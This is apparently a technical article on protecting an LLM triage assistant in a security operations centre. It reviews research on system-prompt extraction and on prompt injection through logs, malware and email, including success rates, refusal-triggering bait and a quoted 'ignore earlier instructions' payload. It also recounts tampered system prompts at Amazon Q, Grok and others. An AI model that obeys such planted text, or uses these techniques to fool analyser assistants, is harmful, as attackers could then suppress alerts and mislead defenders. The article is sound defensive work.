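The threshold in line 4 fits neither description well. Like a key, it is more useful to the SOC when attackers don't know it, but an attacker can estimate it by trial. The engineers also can't change it freely. They may have chosen 20 because most smaller bursts come from employees who have forgotten their passwords, and a lower number would give the analysts too many false alarms.

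Even so, the threshold is still somewhat useful when an attacker knows it. An attacker who stays below 20 failures an hour can make at most 19 wrong guesses per account, or 456 a day. That is far too few to guess a long random password but might be enough for a common one. A second rule that counts failures over a whole week would catch this slower attack, and a second login factor would make a guessed password much less useful. The engineers could also have the SIEM pick a random threshold between 10 and 20 each day. An attacker who read the rule would then not know that day's number, but there would be more false alarms.

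The scanner exception has no such limit. If an attacker takes over one of the scanners, or can make traffic look as if it comes from one, Heron will close all the resulting alerts. The engineers should therefore narrow the exception, for example by applying it only to the kinds of alert that a scan normally causes, and only during scheduled scans. It should also depend on something harder to fake than a name in the user agent field.

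SOCs already use detection rules that attackers can read, such as the thousands that the Sigma project publishes for use in SIEMs. Unlike these public rules, Heron's prompt reveals which alerts a particular SOC has decided to ignore.

### Prompts that developers publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps in its release notes, and xAI has published Grok's. Other companies' prompts have leaked, and Li and colleagues took some of their test prompts from public collections of these leaks. These products remain in use, so a developer can run a popular assistant whose instructions anyone can read.

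A SOC should not publish its own system prompt. A prompt for a general chat app mostly covers tone, formatting and which requests to decline, so it reveals little about how to break into the developer's network, whereas Heron's prompt describes how one SOC watches for intruders. The chat app's developer also benefits from publication, because users can check how it has told the product to behave. The SOC's customers have no similar use for Heron's instructions.

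The engineers could still benefit from asking what they would have to remove before putting Heron's prompt on the shop's website. In the draft above, they would have to remove the last three lines, and code can handle those better anyway.

### How much does a recovered prompt help an injection?

Li and colleagues tried to measure the benefit to an attacker. Their extraction method, ExtraHerO, starts with a template of what a system prompt usually contains, such as a role, a workflow, tools and an output format. It fills in the template one part at a time, using a language model to compare each answer with the template and choose the next question.

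They tested it on a chatbot built on GPT-4o, using 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity:

| Level | Contents | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A role | 100 |
| 2 | A role, plus formatting rules or tools | 250 |
| 3 | A role, formatting rules, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4 | Everything in level 3, plus safety mechanisms | 600 |
| 5 | Real prompts, mostly from commercial products | 4,000 or more |

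An older extraction attack recovered less as the level rose, and it also did worse when the attacker could see only the model's final answer. For that test, Li and colleagues had the model write its reasoning, tool calls and answer separately, and a script deleted the first two before the attacker saw the output. A SOC could do the same, although its analysts may want the tool calls to check Heron's work.

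One of Li and colleagues' examples closely resembles Heron. It is a warehouse stock-control assistant with a rule that applied when fewer than 10 units were left. ExtraHerO recovered the rule, the number and the names of all three tools. It also invented several duties that weren't in the real prompt, such as regulatory compliance, and an attacker with only the extracted text couldn't easily tell which parts were real. This result was unusually good. Across all 150 prompts, ExtraHerO recovered about 31% of what they call structural keywords, meaning role names, tool names, special terms and rules.

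They count these keywords because ordinary similarity scores can mislead. In one comparison, a sentence that reversed the original instruction scored higher than a correct version in a different format. A ban on disclosure also looks more effective when measured by keywords than by similarity. Adding one to the prompt cut ExtraHerO's keyword score from 49.90% to 14.60%, while sentence similarity fell only from 81.41% to 72.64%. Li and colleagues did not design ExtraHerO to get past defences, so an attacker who adapted it might do better.

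To measure the help that a recovered prompt gives in a later attack, they define adversarial utility:

adversarial utility = attack success rate with the recovered prompt − attack success rate without it

The later attack was a prompt injection that tried to make the chatbot print a fixed phrase. It worked 13.33% of the time without a recovered prompt and 76.67% of the time with the text ExtraHerO recovered, a gain of 63.34 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives smaller figures, 6.0% for chatbots and 30.5% for agents, because it compares ExtraHerO with other extraction methods rather than with having no recovered prompt. The 6.0% figure is ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS, the best of those other methods.

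| Method that recovered the prompt | Structural keywords recovered | Injection success | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% | – |
| output2prompt | 0.34% | 40.67% | 27.34 |
| PRSA | 4.79% | 52.67% | 39.34 |
| Plain requests | 16.53% | 54.00% | 40.67 |
| RememberTheStart | 19.96% | 66.67% | 53.34 |
| T-GPS | 10.38% | 70.67% | 57.34 |
| ExtraHerO | 30.89% | 76.67% | 63.34 |

The gain of 63 points probably overstates the value of knowing the prompt, because the attack's request also changed. Without a recovered prompt, the attack used a generic command to disregard earlier instructions, which models often learn to resist. With one, it used a different request and added the recovered text. In the output2prompt row, the success rate still tripled even though the method recovered almost none of the keywords, which suggests that part of the gain didn't come from knowing the prompt.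 A fairer test would have used the same request with a made-up prompt. If output2prompt roughly substitutes for that test, better content accounts for about 36 of the 63 points, but this is only a guess because output2prompt's text wasn't completely wrong.

Li and colleagues suggest that the attack depends more on the system prompt's important constraints than on its exact wording. Resembling a system prompt may also help. Ye and colleagues found that models judge a text's role partly by its style, which would explain why almost any text that reads like a system prompt helps. An attacker could get that benefit from a plausible imitation, without reading Heron's prompt.

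The experiments with agents show a more specific use for a recovered prompt. Li and colleagues tested six agents that operate phones, browsers or PCs, using web pages designed to stop an agent from finishing its task. They learned from the recovered prompt which action would end the task, and they report that this made the attack considerably more successful. The attack worked less well on BrowserUse, so they used the recovered name of one of its tools to send the agent to a different page. This supports SecureFlag's concern about tool names, at least for agents that can act without approval.

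In Heron's case, an attacker might benefit more from being able to rehearse. A stranger who writes to the web log normally gets no feedback. With a copy of the prompt and an account at the same model supplier, they could build an imitation of Heron and test log lines on it privately until one worked, so the real SOC would see only the final version. Removing the key and the scanner list from the prompt wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker needs only the remaining instructions. It is unclear how much an accurate copy would help. Pandey and Bhujang's attacks on log analysis often worked without knowledge of the exact prompt, and an attacker could rehearse against a homemade triage assistant instead.

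### Asking without extracting

The internet services company Akamai measured how much public chatbots reveal when asked directly. Its researchers chose more than 170 websites from a list of the 500,000 most popular, all with assistants built by outside vendors. They asked each assistant single questions about what it could do, what it had access to and what it would refuse to do. They didn't try to extract a system prompt or hold a longer conversation.

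Akamai reports that 85% of the questions about capabilities succeeded, as did 54% of those about searching documents or a knowledge base and 40% of those about forbidden requests. The answers about capabilities are hardly alarming, since a shop's chatbot is supposed to tell customers what it can help with. Those about document search are more useful to an attacker, because an assistant that searches documents may also read text that an outsider has planted in one. Answers about forbidden requests sometimes mentioned internal systems or unauthorised actions, which hints at what the assistant can access.

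Akamai sells a firewall for AI applications and presents the results as evidence that companies urgently need such protection. The study covers only the first step of an attack, so it doesn't measure whether the answers would have made a later injection more successful. Assistants can also be wrong about themselves, as when models in Zheng and colleagues' tests named the wrong developer. Akamai calls its figures a lower bound because a patient attacker would ask more than one question. That seems fair for the amount of information disclosed, but not for its accuracy.

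The contractor could ask Heron the same kind of plain question, and a filter that blocked it would block the analysts too. OWASP recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. The shop could give contractors an assistant that reports ticket status and never receives the triage rules.

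## How does attacker-written evidence reach the model, and how often does it change the result?

The stranger can't question Heron, but Heron reads whatever the stranger sends to the camping shop's web server. The web log is one of several channels that bring outsiders' text to an assistant like this:

| Channel | What an outsider can write | What the SOC learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The requested address, the form contents, headers such as the user agent | Which weakness the sender tried to exploit, and often with which tool |
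| Login attempts | The username and, on Windows, the domain | Which accounts the attacker knows about |
| DNS queries | The name that a computer looks up | Whether malware is contacting its operator |
| Cloud logs | Names of stored files, request parameters | Which data somebody tried to reach |
| Email | Subject, body, hidden text, attachments | Whether the message is phishing |
| Program files | Readable strings, product and version details | What the program might do |
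| Source code | Comments, names, package descriptions | Whether a script or package is safe to run |
| Tickets | A customer's account of a problem, pasted messages | What happened before the alert |

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating intrusions into cloud services, assumes that attackers can write text that appears word for word in the logs. The paper calls this assumption unusual in its field and argues that it should become standard.

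Tickets are easy to overlook as a source of attacker-written text because they seem internal. If a customer sends the shop a suspicious email and an employee pastes it into a ticket, the attacker's text appears under the employee's name. Heron can also introduce such text, because the pipeline saves its reason for a verdict in a ticket, and that reason might quote the stranger's user agent. If Heron later reads the ticket as background to another alert, the stranger's words will look like the SOC's own notes.

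Logging software may shorten an attacker-written field, rewrite some of its characters or drop it. In *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference in 2026, Seymour catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive ingestion into a production SIEM and tested whether text in each one reached and steered the agents that use that SIEM. The abstract lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations and attacker-directed tool calls among the possible effects, but gives no success rates.

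### Why the SOC can't just delete the text

If Heron's engineers removed the user agent from each alert before the model received it, the stranger would lose one place to put instructions, but Heron would no longer notice attack tools whose names appear in that field. The stranger could put the instructions in the requested address instead. If the engineers removed the address too, Heron would have to judge a database attack without seeing the database command.

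Planted instructions are also evidence. An ordinary customer's browser doesn't send messages to a security model, so finding such a message is a good reason to escalate. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, argues similarly that text written to manipulate an analyser reveals something about the file containing it, whatever the analyser decides. The SOC should therefore keep the original record, even if it gives the model a cleaned copy.

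A SIEM may keep its logs for months, so a planted line can take effect long after the request that carried it. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this passive prompt injection. The text stays in storage until somebody's question brings it into the model's context. An analyst might ask Heron in October for anything unusual on the checkout server since June, and the search might return a line that the stranger wrote in July. By then, Heron might have more permissions than it had in July.

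An attacker can't control when the model reads a planted log entry, or be sure that it will. In tests described in the Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, poisoned logs had no effect when the search step failed to retrieve them. This happened with one poisoned entry among 100 logs, and again with a disguised entry among 50. Searches in a security operations center may be more likely to retrieve the planted line, because analysts usually look for suspicious requests and the line sits inside one.

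### What attackers have tried so far

Malware authors have started to put text in their files for the models that read them. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, published by Cisco's threat research group Talos, Fetterman (2026) calls these techniques "AI-analysis evasion".

An early example appeared in June 2025, when someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program, apparently named Skynet by its author, to VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained a message telling any model that read it to ignore its earlier instructions and report no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued with their original task. The program looked half-finished, and Check Point could only speculate why its author included the message.

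Attackers have used source code and email in similar ways. Koi Security found a malicious package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, in which the attacker had written that the package was safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach* reports that the sentence had no function in the code, so it was probably written for an AI scanner. In phishing emails, the security company Sublime found long stretches of harmless text, including a whole romance novel, in a font too small for people to notice. The senders apparently hoped that a model would judge the email harmless because most of its text was. Luke Wescott of Sublime said in IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks* that his team "did not see it work" but could imagine a situation where it would.

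Several samples from 2026 are designed to prevent the model from giving any verdict. Cohen, of the software security company JFrog, examined a package from the Shai-Hulud worm that opened with text resembling a request for forbidden weapons information. The text was meant to trigger the safety filter around the model, so that the model would refuse to continue before reporting the malicious code further down.

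Cohen tried the file on several models. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every setup he tried, while Gemini's blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the hidden code. In the blocked cases, partial answers showed that the model had begun to identify the malware before the filter replaced its answer with a refusal.

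Two groups with suspected links to governments have tried related methods. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, put a comment about nuclear weapons in a script that installs its malware, according to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026). ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes how a scanner's refusal could help the attackers. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that it attributes with high confidence to North Korean-aligned activity. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and other failures, apparently to make an AI agent act as if its own analysis had failed. SentinelLABS reports no test of whether this works.

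Because of these samples, Heron's engineers have to decide what the pipeline should do when the model returns no usable verdict. If the code closes the alert, anyone who can provoke a refusal can get an alert closed. Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and passing the file to other tools or a person. An attacker could then use refusals to create extra work for the analysts, but the analysts would still see the alert.

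In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs customers' code on its network, identified scripts containing comments meant to influence its detection systems. Its paper *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) tested similar comments by adding them to 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, then running seven models on them in 18,400 calls. On the most vulnerable model, detection fell from 90% to as low as 67%. Other versions of the comments worked less well, and some of the largest amounts of added text made models more likely to flag the scripts. Detection was much worse on very large files, whatever the comments said, so a SOC that protected its scanner only against planted text would leave a bigger weakness in place.

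The samples show that attackers consider AI analysis worth evading, but not how often the attempts succeed. Researchers can only describe the samples they catch, so an attack that fooled every scanner would be missing from the record. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), which sorts attacks by their components, lists one observed goal for attacks on AI analysts, the false "no malware" verdict that Skynet's prompt was written to produce. It lists suppressed alerts, skipped escalations and rewritten findings as proposed extensions. The evidence for those proposed goals comes mainly from demonstrations.

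### Demonstrations on security assistants

In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue needed very little effort to change the findings of a simple assistant he had set up to summarise logs. He planted instructions in a web request, an SSH login attempt and a failed Windows login. He used a different model for each, and all three summaries gave a false source address. In the Windows example, the model also named the wrong workstation and advised the analyst to investigate the false address.

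He expected the Windows username field to be too short to hold an instruction, but it accepted far more text than the documentation suggested. Microsoft decided this didn't need an immediate fix.

Each LevelBlue example shows one successful response, so we can't tell how many attempts failed. The system prompts were also only a couple of sentences about helping analysts and summarising logs. The result still matters for Heron because it can propose blocking an address. If the stranger got Heron to report the address of the shop's payment company as the attacker's, an analyst who trusted the summary might block that company instead of the real attacker.

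In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima of NTT DATA tested a more powerful assistant. It investigates computers after a suspected break-in using Velociraptor, a tool that can collect evidence from many machines and run commands on them. Nakajima planted text in a scheduled task on a compromised Windows computer. The text imitated the structure in which tool results reach the model, then claimed to come from a security administrator.

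Nakajima demonstrated that the assistant could overlook the malicious task, accuse a legitimate one, or use its own tools for the attacker, including to run commands on another machine. He reports that a more restricted Velociraptor role would have prevented the misuse of tools, but not the false findings. Commands are also a risk in log analysis, where Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, measured execution rates from 0% to 86.2% across eight models.

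He measured only the attack that hides malicious activity, with 50 trials for each combination of four models and four ways of phrasing the analyst's request:

| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, with a fixed JSON answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
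| Casual | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The same planted text could fail completely or succeed every time, depending on the analyst's request. Nakajima attributes the failures to requiring a fixed JSON answer, which leaves little room to change the output or divert the task. But the request with that requirement also split the work into steps and told the model which signs of trouble to look for, and either could have helped block the attack. The attack shown in his slides tells the model to write a plain sentence, which doesn't fit the required JSON, so an attack adapted to the format might have done better.

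An analyst in a hurry is more likely to type the casual request into Heron's chat window, while Heron's automatic triage always uses the engineers' wording. The chat window may therefore be easier to mislead than the triage, even when both receive the same log line.

### How Pandey and Bhujang tested log analysis

In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026), Pandey and Bhujang report the most detailed public measurements for a SOC. They generated artificial logs of attacks such as database injection, password guessing and suspicious scanning, using the format of two public datasets. Each test used 200 logs, 120 of them malicious. They planted text in one randomly chosen field of every malicious log and left the harmless logs unchanged.

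They used four classes of planted text:

- Direct overrides tell the model to disregard its instructions.
- False authority claims pretend to come from someone senior in the SOC.
- Imitated structure makes the log appear to end and a finished analysis appear to follow.
- Disguised text looks as if it is in an encoded format, though it is actually readable.

The model, gpt-4o-mini, either labelled each log, summarised it, or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack on a label as successful if the model called a malicious log benign, and an attack on a recommendation as successful if it advised doing nothing or discouraged escalation. For summaries, they also counted answers that left out the attack, so a summary could fail in more ways than a label.

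Each task ran under four levels of defence. The naive version had almost no system prompt and no separation between fields. The structured version marked each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The sanitised version also replaced suspicious phrases before the input reached the model. The constrained version used the structured prompt and forced the answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels. The four classes, three tasks and four defences made 48 conditions.

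Direct overrides never changed a label from malicious to benign, but they affected up to 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Disguised text had a success rate of zero in all 12 of its conditions, but this is weak evidence about real encoding, because the planted text only had a prefix that made it look encoded. The zeros also suggest that gpt-4o-mini rarely missed these attacks on its own, so the failures in the other conditions probably came from the planted text.

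The two remaining classes often worked:

| Task and class of attack | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labels, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summaries, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summaries, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendations, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
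| Recommendations, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| **Average of these six rows** | **50.5%** | **33.2%** | **22.5%** | **23.5%** |
| **Reported average, all four classes** | **26.6%** | **17.3%** | **13.2%** | **11.8%** |

Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error for the main results at about 7 to 9 percentage points. The fall from 96% to 38% for imitated structure in summaries is far too large to be chance, but chance might explain the difference between 15% and 22% for false authority in labels.

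The rise from 15% to 33% in that row is more surprising, because the constrained version includes the structured prompt and should be at least as safe. Pandey and Bhujang say this happens because the model has already read the false claim when the constraint applies, and because a choice between two labels pushes more decisions towards "benign". But they list three permitted labels, including "suspicious". Another possibility is that converting a hedged answer into a label lost the hedge. Either way, a fixed answer format isn't always safer, despite Nakajima's results.

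Summaries failed most often, and the failures were hard to notice. The undefended summaries corrupted by imitated structure omitted the attack, played it down, or concluded that nobody needed to act. By Pandey and Bhujang's count, none had an explicit "benign" label, so software that searched for that word would have missed them. That count isn't entirely reliable, because the one corrupted summary they reproduce does describe the log as benign.

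They also built a simulated analyst without a language model, using success rates from older research. It predicted that direct overrides would suppress 92% of malicious logs in the undefended labelling task, but the real rate was zero. An engineer who tested Heron only with the best-known kind of injection would make the opposite mistake of concluding from a perfect score that Heron was safe.

### What the average hides

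Pandey and Bhujang average the attack success rate over all three tasks and all four classes of attack. The average falls from 26.6% with the naive prompt to 11.8% with constrained output, which they call their strongest defence.

Half of the numbers in each average come from direct overrides and disguised text, which almost always failed even without a defence, so including them roughly halves the result. The defences reduce the average success rate from about 50% to about 24% when only false authority and imitated structure are counted. Both averages fall by a little over half, so the defences look about equally effective in relative terms either way, but the remaining risk is twice as large on the narrower average. Constrained output also no longer beats sanitising on that average, although the one-point difference is too small to matter.

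For a defender, the highest figure in the column for the task at hand is more useful than an average over classes, because a real attacker would avoid classes that are known to fail rather than pick one at random. With constrained output, the highest figures are 33% for labels, 38% for summaries and 20% for recommendations.

The harm from a 33% failure rate in Heron depends on how many alerts the attacker has to suppress. If an intrusion sets off only one alert, the SOC has no second chance to catch it. If it sets off three, and each has an independent 33% chance of being closed, all three are closed about 4% of the time, compared with about 31% at the undefended rate of 68%. But these chances are probably not independent, because Heron would likely treat similar alerts in similar ways. An attacker who found wording that worked once could expect it to work again.

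The experiment used one older, small model and artificial logs, so these percentages don't transfer directly to Heron. Newer models may resist false authority as well as gpt-4o-mini resisted direct overrides. But the attacks were also simple and used text fixed in advance.

### Why LogInject's success rate is higher

Karanjai and colleagues published a larger test in July 2026. Their benchmark, LogInject-1.0, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain an attack. The attacks had an average success rate of 83.4%, and a maximum of 88.2%, against three production models without special defences. Combining input filtering, a hardened prompt and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

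The 83.4% from Karanjai and colleagues and the 26.6% from Pandey and Bhujang measure different things. Pandey and Bhujang counted only answers that hid or played down an attack. The attacks in Karanjai and colleagues' study had four goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information, and taking over the output. Caution might make a model harder to trick into calling an attack harmless but easier to trick into raising a false alarm.

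The mix of attacks also affects the overall success rate. The 26.6% includes two classes of attack that almost never worked, and it would be about 50% without them. Pandey and Bhujang's rate for undefended summaries with imitated structure is 96%, higher than any of LogInject's headline results. The models and prompts also differ, so the gap doesn't show that one team's models are more vulnerable than the other's.

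For the same reasons, the similar figures after defence, 11.8% and 8.4%, don't confirm each other. The 8.4% is also an average, so one goal could succeed much more often than the rest. Karanjai and colleagues report a 90.4% reduction, which would bring 83.4% down to 8.0% rather than 8.4%, so the reduction may refer to a different baseline.

Their results include an attack that Pandey and Bhujang didn't try, which spreads the planted text over several log entries. A filter checking entries one at a time finds nothing wrong, but the model reads them together. The attack succeeded 76.4% of the time. Heron is exposed to this attack because it runs several searches and adds all the results to one context. A filter would need to inspect the assembled context as well as the individual log lines.

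If an 8.4% success rate applied to Heron, a stranger who planted text in a dozen alerts could expect about one success. The other eleven alerts would go to an analyst, probably with the planted text still visible. Whether the attack is worth attempting depends on whether anyone reads those alerts before the successful attempt does its damage.

### Overriding instructions and misleading judgement

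Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *ALIBI* that attackers can also get an AI malware analyser to judge a malicious file harmless by putting false context in the file, even though the model still follows its system prompt.

Heron's scanner exception could fail in this way if the engineers had described the shop's scanner only by the name it sends in the user agent field. The stranger could copy that name without writing any instructions, and Heron would close the alert exactly as its prompt requires. The prompt would still be secret and unaltered, and it would still have authority over the model. A model immune to injected commands would make the same mistake.

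The boundary is less clear in the experiments, because a false claim of authority combines an instruction with a statement about the world, such as that somebody senior has already approved the activity. When Pandey and Bhujang told the model that field contents were data and not instructions, the attack's success rate for labels fell from 68% to 15%. This suggests that much of the effect came from the model treating the claim as an instruction. Some of the remaining effect may have come from the model treating it as fact. The phishing emails that Sublime found contain no commands, so telling a model to ignore commands would not help against them.

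False evidence can also deceive human analysts, and intruders were forging it long before SOCs used language models. An experienced analyst protects against this by checking a claim against a record the attacker couldn't have written. If a log entry refers to an approved test, the analyst looks for the approval in the organization's own system. Heron can do the same if it has access to that system and the code labels the fields that came from outside.

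Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support a benign verdict. Heron's code could then keep an alert open if the only cited support came from a field that outsiders can fill in. An alert supported only by the user agent would go to an analyst, while one supported by the asset inventory could be closed. This would stop the simplest cases of borrowed identity, but a citation doesn't prove how the model reached its verdict. The model could cite the inventory even if an outsider's text had influenced its answer, so the code should also check that the inventory entry justifies closing the alert.

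## Who can alter the stored system prompt?

An edit to Heron's stored prompt affects every later alert, whereas a planted log line can mislead Heron only about the alerts whose context it enters, and often fails. The model receives the edit as the developer's instruction, so training it to ignore commands in log data doesn't protect against the edit. If the edit leaves the application's code unchanged, it may also not trigger the reviews and tests that engineers run on code changes.

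This attack requires more access. Anybody can send a web request, but changing the prompt takes a permission, a stolen account or a flaw in the software that holds the text. The difficulty depends on where the SOC keeps it:

| Where the text is | Who can usually change it | When the model receives the change |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Engineers, and build tools with a write token | After the next release |
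| Build package | Whoever controls the build system | When users install the update |
| Database | Administrators, and often the application itself | At the next request |
| Cloud agent configuration | Any account with permission to update the agent | Once the new configuration is live |
| Shared prompt template | Anyone with permission to edit the template | At the next request, in every application that uses it |
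| Memory and rule files | The assistant, its users, contributors to a project | At the start of the next session |

The same prompt often exists in several of these places. Heron's engineers might write it in a repository and use a script to copy it to a database. If an intruder edits the database copy, an engineer who checks the repository will see the approved text and find nothing wrong.

### A write token in Amazon's build system

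In July 2025, Amazon released a version of its AI coding assistant, Amazon Q, that contained an attacker's instructions. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the planted prompt directed the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete cloud resources. The attacker claimed to have gained access just by submitting a pull request, a proposed code change that outsiders can submit to an open-source project.

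Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), describes a weakness in CodeBuild, its service for turning source code into finished software. If CodeBuild automatically built a pull request from a stranger, code in that request could search the build machine's memory and copy the token that CodeBuild used to access the repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token for this project had broader permissions than it should have. The attacker used the token to commit the malicious code, and version 1.84.0 automatically included that code.

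AWS reports that a syntax error stopped the code from executing and that no customer's systems changed. Wiz's *CodeBreach* differs slightly, reporting that the code ran on users' machines but failed because of a typo. In both accounts, the attacker's mistake, rather than Amazon's controls, prevented the damage.

The attacker seems to have added a new prompt rather than edited the assistant's existing one, but write access to the repository would have allowed either. The token's permissions were too broad, and there was no effective check between a commit and a public release. A signature on the release wouldn't have helped, because Amazon's own process built the package and would have signed it. AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0, a fingerprint that customers can use to find the bad copy.

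AWS revoked the token and replaced the release, but four other repositories had a related problem. AWS acknowledged in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) that their filters for restricting builds to trusted accounts were too loose. Wiz researchers showed that they could commit code to one of the repositories. AWS found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaw.

### Grok's prompt changed three times in 2025

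Grok is xAI's chatbot, which answers questions on the social network X. In February, an employee added a line to its system prompt telling it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users noticed the line because xAI let them read the prompt, and that the company reverted it. In a since-deleted post reproduced in Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, xAI's Igor Babuschkin wrote that the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

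By May, xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody got around it. The company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, describes an "unauthorized modification" on 14 May that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. The statement doesn't identify who made the change or explain how they avoided review. Grok's output attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's answer isn't evidence of who edited its prompt.

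xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The failure in May was one of enforcement. A review process offers little protection if the system will accept a prompt that nobody has reviewed.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic and pro-Nazi replies after a different kind of change. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced the replies to an update in the code that feeds Grok. The update, which was live for 16 hours, brought back a set of retired instructions. Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompt history, and he recommended that the public repository update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. Anyone who checked the published file would have read different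 text from what the model received. Heron's engineers could make the same mistake if they verified the prompt file but not the text that the pipeline builds from it.

### Permission to edit an agent in Bedrock

Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service for building AI applications. The security company XM Cyber looked for ways to attack these applications through the permissions around them. Eli Shparaga, one of its researchers, describes eight such attacks in an article for The Hacker News (2026). Two of them involve changing a prompt.

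An attacker with permission to update an agent can rewrite its base prompt, and one with permission to update a managed prompt can rewrite a template that many applications share. Neither edit requires changing the application's code, and Shparaga points out that a template edit takes effect without redeployment. Other permissions would let an attacker weaken the filters around the model, or redirect or delete the logs of its calls.

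This work describes what an attacker could do and doesn't report a real break-in. The attacker would already need a suitable permission, so protection depends on restricting who holds it. Heron's engineers could easily get this wrong. A pipeline that only needs to call the model might run under an account with every Bedrock permission, because that was the quickest way to get it working. Anyone who took over the pipeline could then rewrite its system prompt.

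Shparaga argues that ordinary application monitoring would struggle to detect a template edit because there is no new deployment. But AWS records configuration changes in an account activity log called CloudTrail, so the SOC can watch for the edit itself. The SOC should keep a copy of that log where the accounts that can edit prompts can't delete it.

### The database behind Lilli

McKinsey, a consulting firm, has an internal AI platform called Lilli. In March 2026 the security startup CodeWall published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, which claims that the company's automated agent gained read and write access to Lilli's production database without logging in. CodeWall adds that the database contained Lilli's system prompts, so an attacker could have rewritten them with a single request, but it does not claim that anyone did.

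McKinsey (2026) confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability and says it fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The statement doesn't mention prompts. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's team had proofread and amended the post before publication. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, the post is less likely to contain a serious error about the prompts.

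An independent commentary, *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026), finds the attack plausible but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of the access it claimed. It also disputes CodeWall's statement that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail", because a database can be configured to log every change. The vulnerability is therefore well established, while the claim that the prompts were writable is credible but unconfirmed.

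If CodeWall is right, the immediate failures were a missing login check and unsafe handling of database queries, both familiar problems in web software. The way the prompts were stored made the consequences worse. In *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, D'Angelo (2026) criticises keeping prompts as editable rows among ordinary application data, where a flaw in one feature can expose the instructions for the whole assistant. If Heron's prompt has to be in a database, the account behind the analysts' chat window should be able to read it but not change it.

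### Memory and rule files

Some assistants also load notes from earlier sessions or rules from a project folder. An outsider may be able to change these without edit rights. Microsoft has observed many attempts to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memory through links that fill in a prompt when clicked.

Files that software reads at start-up create a similar risk. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes a flaw in Kiro, another coding tool, that let someone with access to the computer inject instructions and run code through Kiro's settings files without anyone's confirmation. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes how commands in a project's configuration files could run automatically when a user opened the project and chose to trust it. Analysts investigating a suspicious project should therefore open it without loading its settings.

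If Heron's engineers let it save notes about recurring false alarms and read them before each alert, the stranger's log line could cause Heron to save a misleading note. That injection would then affect later alerts, much as an edit to the system prompt would. Heron should only be able to propose notes, and an analyst should approve each one before later alerts can use it.

### From an edit to a running prompt

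The SOC can protect Heron's prompt with controls that software teams already use for code:

1. Separate the right to edit from the right to deploy. An engineer who writes a new line can't put it into production alone, and the build system's token can read the repository but not write to it.
2. Require a second person to approve each edit, and have the deployment system reject any version without that approval.
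3. Keep every version, along with its author, its approver and the reason for the change.
4. Compute a hash of the approved text and sign it. Keep the signing key away from people and programs that can edit the prompt.
5. Have the pipeline check the signature and hash whenever it loads the prompt, before it sends anything to the model.
6. Alert a person to any change in the live prompt, the approved hash or the permissions that protect them.
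7. Keep the last good version ready, so that the team can restore it quickly.

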